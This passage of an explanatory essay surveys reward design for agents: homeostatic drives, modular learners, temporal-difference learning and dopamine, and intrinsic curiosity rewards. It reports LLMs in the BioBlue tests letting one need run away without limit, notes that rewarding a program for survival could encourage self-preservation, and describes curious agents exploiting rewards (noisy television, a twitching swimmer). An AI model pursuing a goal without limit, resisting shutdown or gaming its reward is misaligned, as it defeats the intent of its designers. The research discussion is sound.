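Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity, which leaves out novelty and social contact. Yoshida and colleagues are more hopeful about including social contact. They cite evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger and temperature, regulate social contact much as they do food intake. This is plausible, since people who have been alone tend to seek company and later have enough of it. It is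 harder to identify a regulated quantity that would explain why a favourite piece of music is rewarding.

### Agents trained on it

An agent that learns by trial and error may die before it learns to meet its needs. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents with a single need, whose level started at 30 and had a set point of 0. At each of 1,500 steps, an agent could raise or lower its level by one. The agents moved at random early on because they had not yet learned which was better, but each step away from the set point brought a punishment that made the next such step less likely. On average they converged on the set point, and the largest deviation any of them reached was 61.

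Keramati and Gutkin think this may explain how animals learn to avoid fatal states they have never experienced. But if 60 had been fatal, at least one agent would have died. The agents also moved one unit at a time, which gave them much more warning than an animal gets at the edge of a cliff.

Later work used neural networks and more realistic bodies. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared several definitions of homeostatic reward in agents that had to control their own movements, and found that defining reward as the fall in drive worked best. According to Yoshida and colleagues, simulated agents have learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of keeping their needs in balance, because they had to reach food. The approach has also worked on a physical robot. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic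 optimal control* (2025), simulated foragers that minimised both unmet needs and the effort of moving began to plan ahead when resources were sparse.

Such agents stay active only because their needs keep returning. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) points out that if the agent's internal levels don't fall on their own, it can reach its set point once and then do nothing forever. A designer must therefore choose how fast each need grows as well as the level that satisfies it.

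### One learner or one for each need

The formula combines all the needs into one number. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether keeping them separate works better. Its agents lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. An agent's internal level of each resource started at 0.5, below a set point of 5, and fell slightly at each step. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

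One agent had a single network that learned from the combined reward. The other had four smaller networks, each of which learned from the reward for one need. Each network scored every possible move, and the agent took the move with the highest total. For example, if the food network scored left 5 and right 1, and the water network scored left 0 and right 3, the agent went left because left totaled 5 and right totaled 4. Each agent had roughly 1.09 million adjustable weights.

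The single learner did well only after a long early period of many random moves. The modular agent matched or outperformed the best single learners with only 1% random moves almost from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also makes the agent explore for the others. When the food network determines where the agent goes, the agent reaches places that the water network would never have led it to, and the water network learns what is there.

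Halfway through, the researchers fixed the fourth need at 20, a level the networks had never encountered. The modular agent kept the other three needs steady, but the single learner's needs went out of balance and showed no clear recovery.

Dulberg and colleagues attribute this robustness to modularity, but their formula may be partly responsible. They set n to 4 and m to 2, so a large gap in one need shrinks the reward for closing gaps in the others. With one need stuck 15 units above its set point, closing a gap of 2 in another need gives the single learner a reward of about 0.04 instead of 4. In the modular agent, the network responsible for the second need still receives 4. The single learner may therefore have failed because one need it could not correct made the rewards for the others negligible. Training a single learner on the plain sum of the four separate rewards would show how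 much of the advantage comes from having several learners.

Dulberg's group followed this up in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Across a variety of simulated environments, modular agents coped better with change and with growing numbers of needs. The group attributes this to the agents' built-in exploration and more efficient representation of the world, and suggests that similar pressures may explain why people have so often described themselves as made up of several selves. Separate learners also let an engineer see which need made the difference in a decision.

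### Rewards that run out and rewards that don't

A homeostatic reward is satiable. An agent that starts with a drive of 40 can't earn more than 40 in total, however long it runs, because the drive can't fall below zero. An agent that earns a point for every dollar or click has no such limit, so it always gains from getting more.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, distinguish biological needs, which have a right amount, from goods such as money, which have no natural limit but matter less as they accumulate. They score these goods with a logarithmic function, under which raising a total from 110 to 120 earns 8.7 points and raising it from 1,100 to 1,110 earns 0.9. This favours balance between goods, because adding to the scarcer one always earns more points, but it never gives the agent a reason to stop accumulating them.

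Satiable rewards remove one reason for an agent to go to extremes, but others remain. An agent at its set point can still improve its prospects by making sure it stays there, for example by hoarding water against every conceivable drought.

A designer can tell a language model in words to keep several needs in balance, and BioBlue tests whether the model does so. At each step the model received the current levels, the full history and its rewards, and replied with the amount of each resource to consume. Random changes pushed the levels up and down. The model gained one point for every unit it consumed, but once a need was more than 10 units off target, it lost ten points for every unit of the gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten runs of 100 steps.

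With one need, both models mostly kept the level close to its target. With two, they often did well for a while, then let one level move further and further from its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini ended with the level of the second need 10,978 above its target of 100, while the first was 3 above. Near the end, it consumed 325 units of the second resource in a single step, which earned 325 points but incurred a penalty of about 110,000.

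Pihlakas and Kuriakose liken this to a runaway optimiser, a system that pursues one goal without limit, but they also suggest a simpler explanation, that the model continued the pattern of its own recent answers. The second explanation fits this run better. The model's last large amounts were 310, 315, 320 and 325, which looks more like continuing a number sequence than trying to meet a need, and an agent maximising its reward would have stopped thousands of units earlier.

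The models also had to divide ten units at each step between two goods with diminishing returns, and rewards were higher for an even split. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first good from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. An explicit hint about balance improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

Both models were small and from 2024, far behind the best models of late 2026, and the paper gives no overall failure rates. It therefore shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is now. The points for consumption may also have encouraged the models to consume too much, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open what would happen without explicit rewards. The needs existed only in the prompt, and the rewards never adjusted the models' weights, so the test measures how well a model follows an instruction to keep things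 in balance.

### Set points for an agent without a body

A robot has to charge its battery and keep its motors cool, but a language-model agent has no such obvious needs. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) proposes that a machine's internal variables could include its uncertainty or the stability of its internal representations, as well as energy, heat and mechanical strain. Interoception is the sensing of the body's own condition. In this framework, a variable counts as interoceptive only if it affects what the agent does, so a battery gauge that only shows an engineer a number would not qualify.

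Candia-Rivera lists four things to measure in such an agent. It should track its own internal state accurately, keep its variables within bounds when something disturbs them, adjust how it learns or explores as its uncertainty changes, and revise its goals when its internal state deteriorates. The framework replaces exact set points with preferred ranges and subtracts a cost for leaving them:

reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

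The constant λ (lambda) sets how much the internal cost matters. Candia-Rivera argues that subtracting this cost from the task reward may prevent success at a task from making up for internal collapse. Subtraction alone can't ensure that. If λ is 1, a task with a reward of 50 still leaves the agent with a net reward of 10 when the internal cost is 40. The designer would have to make the cost rise so steeply near dangerous internal states that no task reward could outweigh it.

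Few of these variables suit a language model in a data centre. People and other machines manage its power and cooling, and it can do little about either. Uncertainty is a better candidate because the model can reduce it by looking things up. But an agent with a set point of low uncertainty could also reach that set point by avoiding anything unfamiliar.

Set points don't have to be bodily, though. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn set points for things like financial security, professional status and moral worth, and act to close the gap between each set point and where they are now, as they do with hunger. A designer could give an agent set points for its tasks, such as zero unanswered messages. The agent would then answer messages until none were left, and stop.

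Letting an agent acquire set points also leaves the reward paradox unsolved, because something still has to determine which ones it acquires. If set points can change, the reward may stop being satiable. For example, a person who raises their savings target every time they reach it will always want more. Keramati and Gutkin's proof assumes fixed set points, and they suggest that set points that shift might help explain drug addiction.

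*On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) proposes a less arbitrary basis for reward, which is to maximise the probability of survival directly. It argues that hand-made rewards don't guarantee that an agent will learn to survive. The proposal makes sense for animals, whose set points reflect the conditions in which their ancestors stayed alive. It is much less clear what survival means for a program that its operators can pause, copy and restore, and rewarding such a program for staying switched on would risk encouraging dangerous self-preservation. A program also has no body to determine its set points, so the designer has to choose them, and the formula does not distinguish good choices from bad ones.

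## Learning values from reward, in algorithms and in dopamine neurons

A formula for reward measures how good the present moment is, but to choose its next action, an agent also needs values, which are forecasts of future reward. In the early 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced a method for learning these forecasts, inspired by data on how animals learn. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behaved much as the method would require.

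### The temporal-difference error

If an agent's values are right, the value of the present moment equals the reward it gets now plus the discounted value of the next moment. When the two differ, the gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

error = reward + g × next value − present value

Here g is the discount factor. The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate:

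new value = old value + learning rate × error

The TD error is an exact version of the reward prediction error. Its main advantage is that the agent can calculate it one step later, without waiting for the final outcome. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the example of a rat in a maze that takes a wrong turn many steps before it reaches the dead end. Once the rat has learned that the corridor has a low value, the error occurs at the turn itself.

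Suppose a light always comes just before a drop of juice with a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, and g is 1 to keep the sums simple. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Value of light | Error at the light | Juice | Error when juice is due | New value of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.75 |
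| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | No | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

As the light comes to predict the juice, the error at the juice shrinks and the error at the light grows. When no juice comes on the fourth trial, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

If there is a pause between the light and the juice, value spreads backwards one moment at a time. On the first trial, only the pause gains value, because it comes right before the juice. On the second trial, the light starts to gain value from the pause. After three trials, the pause is worth 0.875 and the light only 0.5.

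An agent that learns from errors learns nothing from a reward it fully expects. Rats show the same effect, which psychologists call blocking. If a light already predicts food and an experimenter starts playing a sound with it, the rats keep treating the light as a sign of food but learn nothing about the sound.

### The match with dopamine neurons

Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. At first the neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a piece of apple or got juice in its mouth. After several days in which a light signalled the juice, they responded to the light and no longer to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its resting rate just when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, with no other cue to mark the time. This pattern matches the one in the table.

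Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded to rewards and to the cues that predicted them. The burst came back if the juice arrived half a second early or late.

Schultz and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast the TD error to the striatum and the cortex, where it would correct predictions of reward and strengthen actions that turned out better than expected. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes later work in which the neurons' responses during a multi-step task followed the TD error quantitatively and reflected the sum of several future rewards.

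*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* identifies a circuit that could compute the TD error. The experimenters stimulated neurons in the striatum that drive dopamine neurons, and the dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in the stimulation. During long stimulation, their activity settled below its resting level, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower. The TD equation implies this result. If value stays constant and no reward comes, the error is g × value − value. With g at 0.9, that is −0.1 for a value of 1 and −0.2 for a value of 2. If the circuit only detected change, activity would have returned to its resting level. The experiment shows that the circuit can compute a TD error, but not that animals rely on this computation when they learn.

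The 1997 model had two weaknesses that its proposers pointed out. First, it needed a separate adjustable weight for every moment after the light to produce the well-timed dip, and almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of time in this way. Second, it broadcast a single number, so a burst of dopamine showed that things went better than expected but not which reward was responsible. An agent that learned from this signal might approach food when it was thirsty. Dulberg's modular agents avoid this problem because they have a separate learner for each need, each with its own error.

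### Many forecasts instead of one

A single average value also does not show risk. An even chance of 1 or 0 has the same average as a certain 0.5, but an animal close to starving should not treat them alike. Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the range of possible rewards as well as the average. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) describes DeepMind's work on this method, which found signs that dopamine neurons also track this range. Some neurons respond as if the predicted reward were high, and others as if it were low.

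Such differences arise if each unit learns at different rates from good and bad surprises. On the even gamble, a unit that learns at a rate of 0.3 from positive errors and 0.1 from negative ones settles at a forecast of 0.75, where the rises and falls cancel out (0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75). A unit with the two rates reversed settles at 0.25. For the certain reward both settle at 0.5, so the gap between them measures the risk. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of coding in the striatum of mice, one step beyond the dopamine neurons. The neuroscientist Joe Paton, quoted by the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), says the same mechanism has greatly improved AI algorithms on complex tasks.

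A learner with a single discount factor similarly cannot tell a reward's size from its delay using value alone. With g at 0.5, a reward of 1 one step away and a reward of 2 two steps away are both worth 0.5. A second learner with g at 0.8 values them at 0.8 and 1.28. The ratio of the second learner's value to the first's is 1.6 for any reward one step away and 2.56 for any reward two steps away, whatever its size, so an agent with both learners can use the ratio to work out when a reward will come.

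*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine neurons differ in this way. Mice learned that four smells predicted water after delays from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay grew. The researchers could work out when the water was due from the whole set of responses. They also recorded 43 of the neurons while the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the neurons' discount factors in the two tasks were correlated (0.45). The differences therefore seem to depend partly on the cells and not just on the task.

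Engineers could build agents with more than one discount factor. Masset and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where some choices needed foresight and others needed attention to the next reward. They report that an agent with one discount factor chose correctly 83% of the time at best, while an agent with two chose correctly 94% of the time.

However, these dopamine neurons discount future rewards steeply. Their average discount factor was 0.56 per second, so a reward nine seconds away was worth less than 1% of an immediate one. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports longer horizons in the ventral striatum of rats than in the upper and outer parts of the striatum. Even so, an animal that stores food for the winter must have some other way to take account of rewards that are months away.

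### Learning backwards from rewards

All these refinements keep the TD error but use more than one version of it. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a rival theory that replaces the TD error, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In this theory, animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it, and dopamine signals which events are worth tracing to their causes.

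In this theory an animal first learns how often a cue came before the reward. It then converts the answer into a forecast using Bayes' rule:

chance of reward after cue = chance that cue came before reward × (frequency of reward ÷ frequency of cue)

Suppose a tone sounds 20 times in an hour and 10 rewards arrive, each just after a tone. A tone came before every reward, so the first term is 1. Rewards are half as frequent as tones, so the chance of a reward after a tone is 0.5.

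The conversion works only if both terms cover the same stretch of past time. The animal updates the first term only when a reward arrives, so if rewards are ten times rarer, each one has to change the estimate ten times as much. TD learning has no such rule. An agent with a fixed learning rate learns the same amount from each trial, however far apart the trials are.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested how the time between rewards affects learning in thirsty mice. The mice heard a brief tone shortly before receiving a drop of sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day, about a minute apart, and the other had 6, ten minutes apart. The first group began to lick in anticipation after 94 trials on average, and the second after 9. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first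 group and 4 in the second. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, so the first group's extra trials did not speed up learning.

The team ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with one-minute gaps learned no faster when they had only six trials a day, or when they also stayed in the apparatus for almost an hour afterwards. Mice with ten-minute gaps still learned quickly when other tones filled the wait. In another group, the tone sounded every minute but was followed by sugar water only half the time, which doubled the time between rewards. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as mice that got sugar water every time. The rule was inaccurate with an hour between trials, when it predicted learning after 1.3 trials and the mice took 3.6.

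Dopamine also dips when an expected reward fails to come. In TD learning, the moment just before the reward gains value no later than the cue does, so the dip should appear no later than the response to the cue. In the mice that got sugar water half the time, however, the response to the tone appeared after 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after 107.

This is strong evidence against the standard TD model of dopamine, but weaker evidence for ANCCR. Burke and colleagues, some of whom proposed ANCCR, found that a TD model fit almost as well if its learning rate grew with the time between rewards. On a measure of fit where lower is better, ANCCR scored 347, the adjusted TD model 353 and the ordinary one 446. They fairly object that nothing in TD learning explains why the rate should grow, but a brain could use TD errors and have a separate mechanism for adjusting how much it learns from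 them. They also accept that a TD model in which animals learn the timing of a reward later than the reward itself might explain the late dips.

Another experiment favours a forward-looking account. After animals have learned that a cue predicts a reward, extra rewards at other times weaken the link. Qian and colleagues found that these rewards weakened it less when a different cue announced them. A simple backward-looking account predicts no difference, because either way the original cue comes before a smaller share of all rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat the two cues as partly the same, so that an announced reward still supports the original link. Repeating the experiment with cues that animals are unlikely to confuse, such as a smell and a sound, would be a good test of this reply.

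Whether brains use TD learning matters less to an engineer than it may seem, because the method works in machines either way. A program in a simulator can have millions of trials. The mice are a better model for an agent that gets a few real rewards a day and would benefit from learning more from each one.

### Errors about things without value

In an interview with Feltman, Pathak and Sugiura (2026), *Learning from unexpected results*, the neuroscientist Kauê Costa says the usual view is that an animal learning about a cue fundamentally learns how good or bad it is. His own experiments suggest that dopamine also responds to errors in predicting things that are neither good nor bad.

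In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played rats pairs of neutral sounds, with A always before B and C always before D, and gave no food afterwards. Every sound triggered dopamine release at first, but the responses to B and D, which the rats could now predict, faded faster than the responses to A and C. In a second group, the experimenters reversed the order so that B and D came without warning, and the responses to B and D returned at once. In a third group, they swapped the partners so that D followed A. Dopamine rose again, though more slowly, so the response depended on which sound the rats expected, not just on whether they expected one.

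These are sensory prediction errors, and a theory in which dopamine signals only reward doesn't obviously explain them. One could object that a new sound is valuable to a rat because it might carry useful information. Costa and colleagues reply that sounds trained this way don't work as rewards, and that if they did, the responses to A and C should have grown with training. Their first point is stronger, since the value of new information would also fade as it became familiar.

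The same places in the striatum showed ordinary reward prediction errors once B began to predict food. The rats then looked for food when they heard A, which had never come before food, so they had combined two things they had learned separately. Silencing part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, removed this ability. But in normal rats A triggered no more dopamine release than C, which didn't fit with the rats' different behavior after the two sounds or with an earlier study's finding that dopamine neurons fired more after A.

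Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* that some dopamine signals reflect the difference between what an animal does and what it usually does. Learning from these action prediction errors would build habits, whether or not those habits lead to reward.

If this is right, dopamine helps to train the world model as well as the values, so finding a dopamine-like error signal in a brain or a program would not be enough to show that the brain or program values anything. Researchers would have to check whether the signal changes with the worth of an outcome when its surprise stays the same, as Gold's team did with music. Modelling and valuing can still fail separately, as they do in musical anhedonia.

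### Wanting and liking

*What is to be Done?* argues that a burst of dopamine is not a signal of pleasure, because neurons that encoded pleasure would respond equally to expected and unexpected rewards of the same worth. Schultz's monkeys presumably still enjoyed their juice after training, yet their dopamine neurons had stopped responding to it.

The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which makes an animal pursue a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. He measures liking by watching animals' facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips when sugar touches their tongue. Mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine levels run faster towards a sweet reward, but their faces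 show no extra pleasure when they get it. Injecting opioid drugs into a small part of the nucleus accumbens does increase lip-licking.

These expressions seem to reflect more than taste, because they change with learning. A rat that has become ill after a sweet drink will gape at it. Rats can make the expressions without most of their forebrain, however, so a sceptic could call them reflexes. The drug trial in which levodopa made people enjoy music more is harder to explain. Music may be a special case because so much of its pleasure lies in expectation. Gold, Frank and colleagues (2013), in *Pleasurable music affects reinforcement learning according to the listener*, hold that dopamine is not directly related to pleasure, but suggest that pleasant musical surprises may be large positive prediction errors. People may also find it hard to tell wanting from liking when they rate a song.

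Someone who builds an agent around the TD error copies at most wanting, not liking. The error can teach an agent to pursue reward, but its equation takes the reward as given. Schultz and colleagues list access to a measure of reward among the things a neural system needs to compute the error. In an animal, liking may be part of that measure, whereas a program calculates it from a formula. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants useful behaviour. But wanting and liking can occur separately in people, as when someone with an addiction craves a drug they no longer enjoy. An agent with only wanting has nothing corresponding to the disappointment of getting what it pursued and finding it poor, unless its designer builds that into the reward.

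### Pain and threat

The TD equation treats a punishment as a negative reward, so an electric shock might count as −1. Animals seem to handle harm differently. Puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not cause the usual bursts in the dopamine neurons Schultz recorded, and very few of the neurons responded to cues that predicted something unpleasant. Schultz and colleagues suggested that other systems might treat the dip in firing after a missing reward as a kind of punishment. They also mentioned an older idea that reward and punishment are opposing processes, each with its own dynamics.

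There are good reasons to track harm and reward separately. A dopamine neuron fires only a few times a second at rest, so its rate can rise far above that level but can't fall far below it, which makes it a poor gauge of how bad something is. Underestimating a predator is also a worse mistake than missing a meal, because the animal may not survive to learn from it. And if harm and reward go into one total, enough food can make up for any injury.

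Perceiving and valuing can also separate in pain, as they do in the listener who hears the melody and feels nothing. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, recognise that something hurts but don't mind it, and may make little effort to pull away.

The separation is only partial. Burke and colleagues also trained mice to expect a shock after a cue, and the mice developed dopamine responses to that cue too. Tripling the time between shocks meant the mice needed only a third as many to learn, so the rule they found for rewards seems to hold for threats.

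Mahajan's Oxford thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (2025), studies agents that combine a system that learns the consequences of their actions with another that makes them withdraw from anything they associate with harm. Suppose the first system gives a path to food a score of 4 and retreat a score of 0, while the second gives the path 0 and retreat 5. With equal weights, retreat wins by 2.5 to 2. If the withdrawal system's weight is only 0.2 and the other's is 0.8, the path wins by 3.2 to 1.

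Mahajan finds a trade-off between safety and efficiency. A strong tendency to withdraw protects the agent while it is learning, but it also keeps the agent away from rewards. An agent that always retreats from the path also never discovers that the danger has gone. Mahajan proposes letting the weight depend on uncertainty, so that the agent withdraws readily when it can't tell what will happen and relies more on what it has learned as outcomes become predictable. This eased the trade-off in simulated grid worlds. The evidence from people is more limited and comes from what Mahajan calls a basic test, in which volunteers chose whether to approach or withdraw in virtual reality.

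The same difficulty arises after an injury, which Mahajan treats as something the agent can't observe directly and has to infer. That would explain why people prod a sore ankle even though it hurts, since they learn from the pain whether it has healed. Someone who avoids every movement that might hurt can't find this out and may keep protecting an ankle that has already healed, which Mahajan proposes as one route to chronic pain. A robot could detect damage in a related way, by learning what sensor readings a routine movement normally produces and treating a large prediction error as a sign that something is broken. It could then change what it does before the fault gets worse.

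## Rewarding curiosity

Animals seek information even when they can't use it. In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported an experiment with two monkeys waiting for water. On each trial, the monkey had an equal chance of getting a large or a small drink and couldn't influence which it got. It chose between two targets on a screen. One led to a symbol that revealed the size of the coming drink, and the other led to a symbol that revealed nothing. Both monkeys came to strongly prefer the informative target.

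A learner that uses only the TD error has no reason to prefer the target that leads to the informative symbol. Suppose the large drink is worth 1 and the small one 0, so the value before any symbol appears is 0.5. The informative symbol raises the value to 1 half the time and lowers it to 0 the other half, so the average is still 0.5. The uninformative symbol leaves it at 0.5. Yet the dopamine neurons that signalled expected water also responded more strongly to the target that led to the informative symbol, as if the information were a reward too.

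The monkeys may have wanted to look forward to a large drink for longer, though bad news came just as often as good. Or they may have learned over their lives that information usually leads to rewards, which would make it a secondary reward, like money. In either case, they valued the information. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues cite later work in which monkeys gave up juice to learn about future rewards, and a study in which people risked an electric shock to find out how a magic trick worked.

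People also seem to track how fast they are learning. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people choose freely among learning games of different difficulty, including one that nobody could learn because its answers were random. People used their success rate to avoid games that were too easy, but the models that best predicted their choices also included learning progress, or how fast their performance was improving.

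Some theorists treat curiosity as more basic than bodily needs. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, point out that rats prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food. They propose that animals ultimately seek the widest variety of future actions and situations, and drink because death would end both. One of their arguments is that an animal with many separate rewards would need another reward to determine which one counts at any moment, then another to determine that, and so on. But the homeostatic formula avoids this regress too, because it combines all the needs into one number. The rats' preference is a problem for a theory based only on bodily needs, but it doesn't show whether animals explore in order to meet their needs or meet their needs in order to explore.

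### Five ways to pay an agent for exploring

An intrinsic reward is one that an agent generates for itself rather than receiving from outside. Engineers have turned curiosity into several intrinsic rewards, and each makes an agent behave differently.

| Reward | What earns it | What the agent tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Reaching a situation it has rarely visited | Spread its visits evenly |
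| Prediction error | An outcome that its world model considered unlikely | Seek surprises, including pure chance |
| Information gain | A result that changes its world model | Try actions whose effects it doesn't know |
| Learning progress | A fall in its prediction errors | Practise what it is getting better at |
| Empowerment | Reaching a situation where its actions have many predictable outcomes | Stay where it has control |

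Prediction error and information gain are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent has tossed a coin 100 times and seen 50 heads, so it gives heads a probability of 0.5. Another head is as surprising as the first one was, so an agent rewarded for prediction error gets as much reward for it. But under the estimation rule that Gruaz and colleagues use, the new head moves the estimate only from 0.5 to about 0.505. An agent rewarded for information gain therefore gets almost nothing, and has a reason to stop tossing the coin.

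Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over outcomes. In a room with four doors that each reliably lead somewhere different, the agent can choose among four outcomes, which gives it two bits of control. If every door led to a random place, the agent might see just as many places, but its empowerment would be zero because it couldn't control which one it reached.

Most of these rewards depend on the agent's world model, because the agent computes them from its own predictions. If the model is poor, a curious agent can easily get the wrong rewards too. Hunger is different, because a homeostatic agent still gets the right reward when it eats, even if its world model is poor.

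### The noisy television

The best-known failure of artificial curiosity is the noisy-television problem. Suppose an agent can either watch random static on a screen or work on a puzzle it can learn. Its prediction error is 0.5 every time it watches the screen, but halves each time it works on the puzzle.

| Visit | Error at the screen | Improvement at the screen | Error at the puzzle | Improvement at the puzzle |
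|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.8 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An agent whose reward is its prediction error starts with the puzzle, which gives it 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the screen. By the second visit the puzzle gives it only 0.4, so it moves to the screen and stays there, leaving the puzzle half learned. An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error gets nothing from the screen. It stays with the puzzle until there is almost nothing left to learn, and then has a reason to look for another one.

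The improvements add up to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, the first error minus the last. As with the homeostatic reward, the total can't exceed the initial gap, so curiosity about each puzzle is satiable even though curiosity as a whole may not be. This holds only if the agent also loses reward when its predictions get worse. If the designer rewards improvement but doesn't penalize decline, an agent that can forget the puzzle can get the same reward again by relearning it.

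Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a general version of the problem for a standard measure of prediction error:

expected prediction error = expected information gain + remaining randomness

The remaining randomness is what the agent couldn't predict even if it knew exactly how its environment worked. All of the agent's error at the screen comes from this randomness. In an environment without randomness, the last term is zero and prediction error works well as a reward.

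Rewarding learning progress avoids the trap in principle, but progress is hard to measure. A real screen might give prediction errors of 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 over four visits. They average 0.5, but an agent that compared only the first two would mistake the drop for fast learning. Averaging over many visits would correct this, but the agent would then take longer to detect real progress.

### Which curiosity suits which world

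Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents with six kinds of intrinsic reward, including novelty, surprise (their term for prediction error), information gain and empowerment. The main environments had 100 places connected by corridors and rooms. Some contained a "sink", a room that is easy to fall into from elsewhere, much as every fatal mistake in a video game sends the player back to the start. Others contained a room with many exits or a room where actions sometimes had random results. The team measured how quickly each agent found every place, how accurate its world model became, and how evenly it spread its visits.

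In 135 further types of environment, seeking information gain was generally best for finding places and building an accurate model, and seeking novelty was best for visiting places evenly. But the ranking depended heavily on the layout. In environments with the sink, agents seeking novelty found new places faster, because agents seeking information tried every action, including the many that led back to the sink. A room with many exits favored agents seeking information, because learning where all the exits led required returning to the room after it was no longer new. Agents seeking surprise lingered in the random room, as expected from the television example.

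An agent that weighted novelty and information gain equally came close to the best performance on all three measures. It also did very well at collecting outside rewards, which is probably what most engineers want curiosity for. Gruaz and colleagues conclude that novelty and information gain are the main axes of curiosity, though this conclusion is about useful ways to explore rather than what animals do. They note that one earlier study found novelty to be the main driver of human exploration, but it used a layout much like a straight line, which favours novelty. Novelty was one of the best rewards for finding places in that kind of layout, but one of the worst in branching layouts.

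Empowerment did badly everywhere in these simulations. An agent that hasn't tried an action can't predict its result, so unexplored places seem to offer little control and the agent stays where it is. Control can still be useful alongside curiosity. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) added lava, which killed the agent, and ice, on which it slipped at random. The agent that sought information discovered the most but often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. The agent that sought empowerment never left its starting place and never died. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

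That agent knew its exact position on the grid. Mantiuk and colleagues also tested agents that had to learn from images how to tell situations apart, and curiosity failed in new ways. The agent seeking novelty could earn reward without exploring, because its internal description of the world kept changing slightly and made familiar places look new. The agent seeking information became fixated on walls that moved at random. Information gain should in theory ignore randomness, but the agent's reward only approximated it, because the exact calculation would have taken too much computing. Empowerment worked better in the unpredictable environments, where the agent kept moving to stay in control. A designer therefore has to check the approximation an agent uses rather than rely on the definition of the reward.

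### The swimmer that twitched

A curious agent with a body can earn its reward by moving on the spot instead of exploring. In a seminar, Reece Keller, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, showed a video of a simulated swimmer that was rewarded for prediction error. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, Hadi's write-up of the seminar, reports that the swimmer twitched its joints in place and never approached a ball it could have played with. Twitching produced enough error in its world model's predictions that nothing pushed it towards more organised behaviour.

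Keller, Kirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, looked for a better reward by modelling young zebrafish, which explore and hunt without training. In the experiment they modelled, a researcher holds a fish's head still in front of a moving image that simulates a current. When the researcher stops the image from responding to the fish's tail movements, swimming has no visible effect. The fish struggles, gives up for a while and tries again. Agents given one of several standard curiosity rewards didn't show this pattern. Some swam at full power throughout, and others stopped for good.

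Keller's agent first swims freely and learns how water normally responds. It keeps this model fixed and learns a second one in the experiment. The reward compares the current gap between the two with a running average of that gap:

reward = |current gap − average recent gap|

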